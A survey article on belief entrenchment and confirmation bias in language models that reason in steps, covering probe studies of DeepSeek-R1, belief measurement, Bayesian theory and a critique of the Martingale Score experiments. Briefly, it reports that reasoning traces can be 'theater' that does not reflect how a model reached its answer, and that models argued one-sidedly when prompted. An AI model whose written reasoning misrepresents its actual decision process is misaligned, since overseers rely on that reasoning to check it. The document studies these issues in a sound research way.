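# Belief entrenchment and confirmation bias in language models that reason in steps

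## Belief, step-by-step reasoning and confirmation bias in language models

Belief entrenchment in a language model is a systematic tendency for the beliefs it expresses to move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence. Research on it combines methods from machine learning for reading a probability off a model's output with the older idea of confirmation bias from the psychology of reasoning. The subject began to matter more in practice once developers started building models that write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often helps, most clearly in mathematics, but it is less clear whether it leads a model to correct its first impression or to argue for it.

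Step-by-step reasoning seems to leave a model's early answer unchanged in some cases and reverse it in others, even within one model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as it answered multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate which answer it will finally give. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 wrote any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate did not change. Another question asked for the output of a short print command in Python 3. The probe at first favoured an answer based on the older Python 2 syntax, and its estimate for that answer rose to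 90% as R1 went through the options. Up to that point, the reasoning seemed to be reinforcing a mistake. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's estimate switched.

In the "New World Order" case, the model's first answer was right, so keeping it doesn't prove a fault. One trace cannot show whether the model would have kept a wrong answer just as firmly.

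### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

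P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, including those it produced. In ordinary generation, it cannot go back and delete text, so a bad guess in the first sentence is still part of the input when the model writes the last one. The model can only override it with later text.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. At first people got one by asking, with a line such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer,

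P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

A model's initial leaning can distort either factor. A model that leans towards "yes" may write down only reasons for "yes", which distorts the first factor. Or it may write a balanced list of reasons and answer "yes" regardless, which distorts the second.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever earns reward. Boppana and colleagues point out that the reward depends mainly on the outcome, so it does little to make the chain an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

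Some models can run with step-by-step reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared directly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a rule-guessing game with thinking mode off and then on. Qwen3-32B wrote about 7 tokens per turn with thinking off and about 1,030 with it on, and the share of games it solved rose from 33% to 41%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 6% to 21%.

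### Four kinds of iteration

Studies of "reasoning" cover at least four procedures, and a result from one of them need not carry over to the others.

- One long chain. The model works through the question in a single pass, and the only new material is its own text.
- Revision of a draft. A finished answer goes back into the prompt with an instruction to check it, so the conclusion is on the page before the checking begins. Jhaveri and colleagues use a task of this type when they test whether models can repair their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems.
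- Debate between copies. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had two copies of the same model take opposing positions, which guarantees that somebody writes down the other side.
- Evidence arriving over turns. In the rule-guessing game the model states a guess, proposes a test and gets a yes or no from outside, for up to 45 rounds.

Of these, only a search for external evidence necessarily brings in new information about the world. In a chain of reasoning, a revision or a debate, the model may just be reworking information it already had. That can still be a good reason for a belief to change, since people also change their minds by working something out, but it makes a fair standard harder to define. He and colleagues tested single chains and debates, and left the search for external evidence to later work.

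### Three ways to measure a belief

This report uses "belief" as He et al. do, for what a model expresses through its output. They leave open whether models hold beliefs the way humans do. An expressed belief is the probability that a model's output conveys for a claim. The prior is that probability before a stretch of reasoning or a piece of evidence, the posterior is the probability afterwards, and the belief update is the posterior minus the prior. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the update is +0.15.

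The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to choose among ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). This works on any model, even if the provider hides its internal probabilities.

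When a model's internals are open, researchers can use token probabilities instead. Wan and colleagues treat the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options directly after the question, before any reasoning, as its prior belief. They measure the strength of this belief by entropy, scaled so that an even spread over the options scores 1 and certainty scores 0. For example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.12, which indicates a strong belief. Boppana and colleagues use a method they call forced answering to measure belief at any step in the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at that step, prompt the model for its answer, and take the probabilities of the four answer letters.

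For the third method, He and colleagues use a second model, usually GPT-4o, as a judge that reads the reasoning and fills in a probability after each step. They prefer this method because they consider both token probabilities and self-reports unreliable, and because the text is what a user sees. It also works on open-ended questions. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, on 20 and 18 problems, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models. However, the prompt asks the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the rating mixes the confidence that the reasoning conveys with the judge's own view of the question. The human raters had the same task, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show how much each contributes to the rating.

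These measures can disagree badly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models, none in a reasoning mode, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemma 4 31B stated 100 on more than 98% of the items, yet all four models got fewer than half of the questions right. Stated confidence that hardly varies cannot show which answers are likely to be wrong, and token probabilities did this better. Kumaran measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the models and two question sets, token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 and stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68.

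Kumaran also found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later keep its answer, or withdraw it and say "I don't know", than of whether the answer was right. This complicates research on entrenchment, because a study that relies on stated confidence may be measuring the model's commitment to its answer from the start.

The gap appears in more than one model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same items. This does not mean that token probabilities are always the better measure. Earlier comparisons disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a reason: which signal looks better can change with how the comparison is run, even when the answers are identical.

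Reading the text can also reveal a model's belief later than measuring its token probabilities. On easier questions, Boppana and colleagues could recover R1's final answer by forced answering well before a second model could predict it from only the reasoning so far. A judge reading the text might therefore record a late change of belief when the token probabilities had settled long before.

### Confirmation bias in psychology

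Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs or a current hypothesis. The term usually refers to doing this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case. People show the bias even when testing hypotheses they have no reason to care about. This unmotivated form is easier to apply to language models because it requires no claim about what a model wants.

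The bias can act at several points, one of which is the search for evidence (biased search). The classic example is an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants were told that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried to find the rule by proposing other triples, to which the experimenter answered yes or no. Many guessed something like "successive even numbers" and then tested triples that fitted their guess, such as 6-8-10. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so the answer to every such test was yes, which did not rule out the wrong guess. Six of the 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt.

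Biased interpretation concerns evidence already in hand. An observation D supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that the ratio P(D | H) / P(D | not H) exceeds 1, meaning that D is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Nickerson cites evidence that people often consider only P(D | H). If a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it, the ratio is 1 and the symptom is not evidence for the diagnosis, but someone who considers only the first figure may take the symptom as support.

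In biased recall, people more readily think of reasons for the side they favour, though participants in one of the studies Nickerson reviews could give reasons for the other side when asked. In another of these studies, children and young adults remembered the evidence as fitting their theory better than it did.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, had already objected to reading too much into Wason's result. They argued that his participants followed a positive test strategy, trying cases that they expected to fit. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the real rule. If the guess is "increasing by 2" and the real rule is the broader "increasing numbers", positive tests can never refute the guess. If the real rule is the narrower "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1-3-5 gets a "no" and refutes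 the guess, while tests that break the guessed rule can never do so. Wason deliberately built a task of the first kind. A preference for positive tests is therefore often reasonable, and counting such tests does not by itself establish a bias, whether a person or a language model proposes the triples.

In a model, search corresponds to the tests or queries it proposes, and interpretation to the weight it gives to evidence in its prompt. Recall roughly corresponds to the facts from training that appear in a chain of thought. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a commonsense question about playing the guitar, where the reasoning focuses on "making music" and leaves out other relevant facts. This pattern could have several causes, including sycophancy (shifting towards what the user seems to believe), the influence of the model's own earlier output, or anchoring on a value that happens to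 be in the context.

### Perseverance, overconfidence and calibration

Belief perseverance is keeping a belief after information has firmly contradicted it. The person barely updates when they should update a lot, and this can happen even if they looked for evidence fairly. He and colleagues define belief entrenchment in terms of how beliefs change, and they look for it across many questions because a single update towards the prior view may be justified. Their test uses the martingale property, which requires a rational agent's expected future belief to equal its present belief.

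Overconfidence, by contrast, concerns the level of a belief at one moment. A model can be overconfident from its first token without its confidence ever changing. Researchers detect overconfidence by checking calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to claims and how often those claims are true. When a well-calibrated model assigns claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. Gemma-3-4B, one of the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, was poorly calibrated. It answered 15.7% of the items correctly, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.50 for its token probabilities and 0.78 for its stated confidence.

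The Brier score puts a single number on the quality of a set of probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between each probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of five claims, and four of them turn out to be true. Each true claim contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and the false one contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. The model is also perfectly calibrated on this small set.

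If the model then reasons for longer, learns nothing new, and raises every belief to 0.95, the true claims contribute 0.0025 each, the false one contributes 0.9025, and the score worsens to 0.1825. Yet the model's beliefs moved closer to the truth on four of the five questions. Someone who checked only those four would conclude that the longer reasoning had helped, because the worsening comes entirely from the fifth.

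## When keeping a belief is rational and when it is not

A model that raises its beliefs from 0.8 to 0.95 without learning anything has made a mistake. A model that still holds a belief at 0.86 after reading good evidence against it may have done nothing wrong. The right size of an update depends on where the belief started as well as on the evidence. This is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, in its odds form. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies them:

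odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true cuts the odds of the claim to a third. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 19 to 3, a belief of 0.86. An agent that starts at 0.60 has odds of 3 to 2, which fall to 1 to 2, a belief of 0.33. Only the second agent now thinks the claim is probably false, although both gave the evidence the same weight. The first agent would need three independent pieces of evidence this strong before its belief fell below one half.

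A model that keeps its answer after a counterargument is therefore not necessarily irrational. To establish that it is, an experimenter has to show either that the model had no good reason to be so confident in the first place or that the counterargument was strong enough to overturn that much confidence.

Doubt about a source can also make it rational to keep a belief. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. Such a request is so improbable that it may suggest a scam, so it is reasonable for the reader to infer little from it about the acquaintance's finances.

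### The martingale property

The martingale property concerns the average update. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. An agent that does not yet know which will happen can split its belief in H into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The last expression takes the two beliefs that the agent might end up with, multiplies each by the probability that the agent gives to ending up there, and adds them. That sum is the expected posterior, and it equals the prior. The law of total expectation extends the result to any number of possible observations D:

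E[ P(H | D) ] = P(H)

The property is named after the martingale, which in mathematics is a sequence of quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

Suppose an agent believes hypothesis H with probability 0.8, and evidence E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false.

| What happens | Probability | Belief afterwards | Probability × belief |
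|---|---|---|---|
| E turns up | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.78 = 0.923 | 0.72 |
| E does not turn up | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.364 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, the belief the agent started with.

The agent in this example is right to expect support. It thinks its belief will probably rise by 0.12, with a 22% chance that it will fall by 0.44 instead. The direction of the update is therefore fairly predictable, although the average change is zero. He et al. informally describe the property as meaning that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update, which is a little too strong. Someone who only counted how often an agent's belief moved towards its first view would wrongly find entrenchment in a perfect Bayesian.

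If an agent can predict the average change in its belief, it should have made that change already. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) imagine a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, and who therefore already believes it today. Similarly, an agent that assigns a claim a probability of 0.8, but expects to assign it 0.9 on average after further thought, already has reason to prefer 0.9. It should move to 0.9 now, which leaves no predictable change.

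The proof assumes that the agent keeps the same prior throughout. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that an agent can be Bayesian at every stage and still lack the martingale property if its prior changes with the amount of data. A model that changes its interpretation of the question partway through its reasoning may lack the property for a similar reason.

### Whose expectations count

The expectation in the formula is the agent's own, and the agent expects no drift only because it doesn't know whether H is true. An observer who knew would expect the agent's belief to move toward the truth. In the example, the agent ends with an average belief in H of 0.867 if H is true and 0.531 if H is false. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that, in general, each further observation raises, on average, a Bayesian's belief in whichever hypothesis is true.

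This becomes a problem when researchers apply the property to a set of real questions, because it holds there only if the agent's priors are calibrated on that set. Suppose an agent holds 100 claims at 0.8 and sees evidence like E for each. Its average belief afterwards is 0.80 if 80 of the claims are true, 0.85 if 95 are true, and 0.73 if only 60 are true, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly every time.

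The case with 95 true claims is hard to interpret because underconfidence looks like entrenchment. With mirror-image evidence, claims held at 0.2 of which only 5% are true would sink to 0.15, so beliefs on both sides would move further in the direction they already leaned. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, moving beliefs back towards the middle. The models that Kumaran tested stated far too much confidence, and if a model like that became still more confident as it reasoned, poor calibration would be a weak explanation. But the rise could also come from how researchers measure the belief. Suppose a model opens with cautious wording that a judge rates at 0.6, on questions where its first guess is right 90% of the time. The rated belief will rise as the wording comes to match that accuracy, even if the reasoning is unbiased.

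Calibrated priors are still not enough if the agent misjudges its evidence. Noor and Yang model an agent that thinks a source may not work as described. Suppose a source gives the right answer 80% of the time, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is tossing a coin, and so treats it as 65% reliable. If the agent's prior is 0.8, its belief rises to 0.88 after a supporting report and falls to 0.68 after an opposing one. Supporting reports arrive 68% of the time, so its average belief afterwards is 0.818. From a prior of 0.2, the average is 0.182. A regression of updates on priors would give a slope of about 0.06, even though the agent follows Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang show that this confirmatory pattern appears when the real source is more accurate than the alternative the agent considers, and that beliefs drift back towards the middle when it is less accurate.

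Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks which patterns of belief could come from an agent that uses Bayes' rule with some possibly mistaken view of its evidence. For a yes-or-no claim with a prior strictly between 0 and 1, any pattern could. For example, an agent that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 every time may have assigned probability 1/9 to seeing evidence that would refute the claim outright, which never came. Its expected posterior was then 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0 = 0.8, which equals its prior. The average of the actual posteriors has to equal the prior only if the agent is right about how likely each kind of evidence is.

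He et al. cite Molavi's *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025) for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but Molavi's theorem is much more permissive. Molavi even doubts that testing for Bayesian updating is feasible in many environments.

This seems to be a limited problem for the study of language models. An agent that expects a refutation one time in nine, but meets none in a thousand questions, is badly wrong about its evidence. It is still mistaken if we call it a misspecified Bayesian instead of a biased reasoner, and a user who relies on its answers is still misled. Diagnosis is harder, though, because a predictable drift doesn't show whether the fault lies in how the model updates or in what it assumes about its sources.

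### Changing one's mind by thinking

In the examples so far, new evidence came from outside. A plain chain of thought adds no new evidence, so probability theory, strictly applied, allows no update. It assumes that an agent is already certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

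A real reasoner can rationally update a belief by thought alone because it is uncertain about the results of its own computation. Before it calculates a digit, a sensible probability that the digit is a 7 is 0.1. Afterwards the probability is 1 or 0. The expected probability after the calculation is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as before, so the martingale property holds with the result of the calculation in place of evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea of weaker rules for limited reasoners back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

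Their own proposal, logical induction, treats beliefs as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a reasoner with a belief of 0.5 must be willing to buy or sell the share at 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits against it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that does has "no expected net update":

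Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[ Pₘ(φₙ) ]

Here Pₙ(φₙ) is the reasoner's belief on day n in the nth statement of a series, m is some later day, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This means a reasoner should not expect longer thinking to make it more or less convinced on average.

This gives some theoretical backing for applying the martingale property to a chain of thought. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for language models in this way, without outside evidence: given the question and the answers a model has generated so far, the expected value of its later predictions should equal its current prediction.

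This support is weak, though. The theorem about logical inductors holds only in the limit, with poor bounds on how fast a reasoner gets there, so it guarantees nothing about a few thousand tokens of text. It also doesn't rule out terrible reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and expects to work out the answer later, then believe the opposite. Its expected update is zero, because 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but it will always end up wrong. A separate theorem about trust in their future beliefs rules this out for logical inductors. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper, gives a rough version of that theorem, in which a logical inductor gives a statement a probability of at least 0.95 on the supposition that it will later give that statement a probability above 0.95.

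The simplest reasoning error is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a model's belief in a claim starts at 0.6, and it finds a new argument that it would be three times as likely to find if the claim were true as if it were false. Its belief should rise to 0.82. If it then restates the argument twice in other words and treats each version as new evidence, its belief rises to 0.98. If the argument was already behind the initial 0.6, its belief should not have changed. A model can also go wrong by looking only for supporting reasons. It will find some for almost any claim, true or false, so finding them is weak evidence.

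### Rational agents who draw apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can rationally become more certain of opposing views after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists have often treated this pattern, called belief polarization, as proof of irrationality. In the paper's example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2. Both see a test showing high cholesterol, and both become more confident in their original diagnosis. This can be rational if high cholesterol points to Disease 1 when blood sugar is low and to Disease 2 when it is high, and the doctors expect the patient to have different blood sugar levels.

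Suppose, for illustration, that high cholesterol has probability 0.8 when the disease and the blood sugar match in this way and 0.2 when they do not. Dr A gives Disease 1 a probability of 0.6 and low blood sugar 0.9, so high cholesterol is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, times as likely under Disease 1 as under Disease 2. The test result raises Dr A's probability for Disease 1 from 0.6 to 0.81. Dr B gives Disease 1 a probability of 0.4 and low blood sugar 0.1, so the same result raises Dr B's probability for Disease 2 from 0.6 to 0.81.

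Jern and colleagues also show that if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. They can rationally move apart only if they hold different beliefs about some third factor that affects the evidence by a route other than the hypothesis. Jern and colleagues' earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), found in simulations that polarization was relatively common among the Bayesian models it considered.

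They then apply the analysis to the best-known polarization experiment, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and both groups became more extreme in their views. This could be rational if participants thought that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most experts disagreed with the participants' own view. They would then expect experts to report evidence against that view whether or not it was true, so a study supporting it would be more surprising and more convincing. In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly offered another defence, arguing that people examine unwelcome evidence more closely and may find real flaws and alternative explanations, which they are right to take into account.

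The main objection to these accounts is that they explain why people diverge, but not why they do so predictably. Before seeing the test, Dr A thought a normal cholesterol result was also possible, and it would have lowered the belief in Disease 1 to 0.35. Averaged over the possible results, Dr A's expected belief was still 0.6. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that real polarization is different, because people can often predict from their social and professional circles which way their opinions will move. On standard Bayesian assumptions, no set of background beliefs can make such predictable shifts rational.

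In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst rejects the standard assumptions rather than concluding that people are irrational. He argues that evidence can be ambiguous, so that the rational response to it is uncertain, and that a series of updates can then predictably polarize a person even though each one is expected to improve accuracy. If he is right, a martingale violation on ambiguous material would not by itself prove irrationality. Whether it harmed accuracy would have to be tested separately.

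### Is it ever right to look for confirmation?

Some researchers defend confirmation bias in the choice of evidence. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) consider someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and must choose among newspapers with different slants. They calculate which slant is least likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. At a prior of 0.5 the best source is neutral, but as the prior gets stronger, the best source leans further towards the favoured answer. When the person samples repeatedly, the same strategy needs the least memory, and the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of samples.

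The result depends on an unusual assumption, that the reports of different sources have no joint probability distribution. The probability that two newspapers would give a particular pair of answers is then undefined, so Brody and colleagues use quantum probability. The defence applies only where this assumption holds.

Even where the argument for choosing a friendly newspaper succeeds, it doesn't justify entrenchment. The reader still updates by Bayes' rule after reading the paper. With the settings that Brody and colleagues use for their graphs and a prior of 0.8, their formula gives a belief of 0.84 after a supporting report and 0.16 after an opposing one. The reader expects support about 95% of the time and learns little from it, while the rare opposing report reverses the belief. The expected posterior is still 0.8. It would be irrational to choose the friendly newspaper and then update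 on its support as if it had come from a neutral one.

Brody and colleagues also review more modest defences of confirmation bias. Focusing on an initial hypothesis may save effort, and in some simulations a moderate bias helps groups make decisions, depending on how scarce resources are. These arguments support the claim that the bias is useful in particular circumstances, not that it is a correct response to evidence. Studies of people do not always find that the bias changes when rewards change.

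### What a test has to show

To call a model entrenched, an experimenter has to show that its average update depends on its prior, so that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. It isn't enough that the model finished more confident than it began on a set of questions. A drift towards "yes" that is equally strong at every prior is a different fault. Noor and Yang illustrate it with a student who underestimates how freely an advisor gives praise, and so ends up, on average, with too high an opinion of the work, whatever the student thought of it before.

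The experimenter also has to rule out that the model started out underconfident. When the answers are known, the experimenter can check whether the priors were calibrated and whether the extra confidence improved or worsened the Brier score. A better score doesn't fully rule out entrenchment, since the model may have learned something real and still raised its confidence too much. When there are no known answers, as with questions about values, a positive result could reflect entrenchment, underconfident priors or misjudged evidence, and the experimenter can't tell which.

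A more direct method is to give the model evidence of known strength and compute the correct posterior. The evidence should multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the model believed beforehand, unless the model has background beliefs like those that separated the two doctors. The experimenter would have to set those background beliefs in the prompt.

A model can pass the martingale test by ignoring everything it reads. Its belief never changes, so its average update is zero at every prior. This is an extreme case of belief perseverance, and detecting it requires evidence strong enough to change a reasonable agent's mind.

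## The Martingale Score and the evidence for belief entrenchment

The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is the slope of a graph of an agent's belief updates against its priors. The martingale property implies that a rational agent's average update should be zero at every prior, so the graph should be flat. The score is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, and a positive score counts as entrenchment.

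To compute it, a researcher collects the model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fits

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The score M is the ordinary least-squares estimate of β₁:

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

Here bᵢ is the prior on question i and Δbᵢ is the update. Suppose a model's priors on four questions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its updates are −0.10, −0.02, +0.03 and +0.09. The average prior is 0.5 and the average update is 0. The numerator is 0.030 + 0.002 + 0.003 + 0.027 = 0.062 and the denominator is 0.20, so M = 0.31. On average, a prior 0.1 higher goes with an update 0.031 higher.

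He et al. considered two other measures. They tried predicting only whether a belief would rise or fall, but this ignored the size of the updates and gave results that looked random. They rejected R², the share of the variation in updates that the prior explains, because it also depends on how much the updates vary for unrelated reasons.

The paper proves that if the martingale property holds, the expected score is zero and the estimate approaches zero as the number of questions grows. But a score of zero doesn't imply that the property holds, because a model that raised every belief by 0.1 would violate it on every question and still score zero.

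### The experiments

The main results cover six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 is the only one trained to reason at length before answering.

The questions came from three domains. For forecasting, He and colleagues took questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market, and looked for events the models could not have memorised. For questions about values, they used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite counterarguments. For paper review, each model played an area chair at the machine-learning conference ICLR and decided whether to accept a paper, given its abstract and the arguments in the reviews. Forecasting and paper review have outcomes to check against, although in paper review the outcome is only the conference's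 decision.

Each model reasoned either in a chain of thought or in a debate between two copies of itself. For chains of thought, the experimenters asked the model to leave an empty line between steps, so that each paragraph counted as a step. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question. The model received either no system prompt, a critical-thinking prompt with instructions to consider that it might be wrong, or a prior-conforming prompt with instructions to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the other side. There were 108 setups in all, 54 of them with chains of thought, and each point in the accuracy analysis uses more than 100 questions.

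The judge, GPT-4o, rated the belief after every step. The published scores measure the change over one step, so small values can compound over several steps. If the fitted line crosses zero at a belief of 0.5 and the slope stays at 0.10, each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.1 on average. After five steps, a belief of 0.60 reaches 0.66 and a belief of 0.80 reaches 0.98. With a slope of 0.037, the same beliefs reach only 0.62 and 0.86.

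### The results

With chains of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those differed significantly from zero. He et al. report average scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. The paper review figure is an average of absolute values. It falls to 0.057 if the three negative scores keep their signs, as they do in the table below.

| Domain | Chain of thought: average score | Positive and significant | Debate: average score | Positive and significant |
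|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

With a chain of thought, every model scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting, whatever the system prompt. This is worrying because nobody can check the answers to questions about values. Forecasting was the least prone to entrenchment of the three domains, according to both the scores and the regression in the appendix, although the paper's abstract lists it as more prone.

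None of the 18 scores for debate in forecasting was significant, and 12 were negative. From a regression that pools all the setups, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. This is less clear from the table, because debate scored much higher than chains of thought in paper review, and the simple averages over all three domains are almost equal, at 0.068 for debate and 0.065 for chains of thought.

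Debate may also lower the score for a mechanical reason. If the speakers alternate, the judge's rating will tend to rise after a speech for "yes" and fall after the reply. High ratings are then followed by falls, which lowers the slope even if neither speaker changes position. He et al. report that debate updates cluster around two values, which fits this explanation. It would be fairer to compare the judge's belief before the debate with its belief after the last speech.

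The system prompts help check the score, because telling a model to defend its existing belief should raise it. In forecasting with chains of thought, the average score was indeed highest with the prior-conforming prompt, at 0.062, compared with 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt. Over all domains and techniques, He and colleagues report averages of 0.082, 0.075 and 0.072, in the same order, but the differences are well within the margins of error of 0.014 to 0.018. When the scores keep their signs, the averages are 0.064, 0.070 and 0.066, which no longer follow the expected order. In the pooled regression, however, the tendency toward entrenchment is much stronger with the prior-conforming prompt, though it does not differ significantly between the critical-thinking prompt and no prompt.

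He and colleagues argue that their instructions don't cause the entrenchment, since it appears with no system prompt and even when the prompt warns against it. This seems to rule out the prompt as the cause of the positive slopes, but not the method of measurement, which was the same in every condition.

DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model, and the differences among the others were small and not significant. On r/ChangeMyView, R1 scored about 0.05 with each prompt, half the average for the domain, and its updates were more likely to move toward the truth than those of the other models. These results are not enough to credit its training in long reasoning, because R1 was the only model in the comparison with such training. He and colleagues say they have not studied this kind of reasoning systematically.

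### Does a positive slope mean worse reasoning?

A positive slope means that beliefs spread apart, and whether this is a mistake depends on how often the claims are true. Suppose a model gives half its claims a prior of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and after reasoning it moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. The slope is 1, far above any slope measured in the experiments.

If 10% of the claims with low priors and 90% of those with high priors prove true, the model began underconfident and its reasoning corrected this, improving the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09. If the shares are 30% and 70%, the priors were already calibrated, and reasoning worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score the model would get by answering 0.5 to everything. The Martingale Score is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

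He et al. tried to settle this by comparing Martingale Scores with Brier scores across setups. For chains of thought in forecasting, their fitted line predicts a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero, and worse than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The association remained in regressions that controlled for domain, reasoning technique, model and prompt.

This is their best evidence that the positive slopes reflect a fault, but it has several weaknesses. The analysis uses the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it treats a setup in which beliefs drift back toward the middle the same as one in which they become entrenched. It can therefore show that predictable updates of either kind are associated with poor forecasts, but not that entrenchment in particular is.

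He et al. say they demonstrated causality in forecasting, but a correlation across setups can't establish causation, even with controls. A model that knows little about an event might both argue one-sidedly and forecast badly. An experimenter could test causation by keeping the questions and priors fixed, varying only how one-sided the reasoning is, and comparing the Brier scores.

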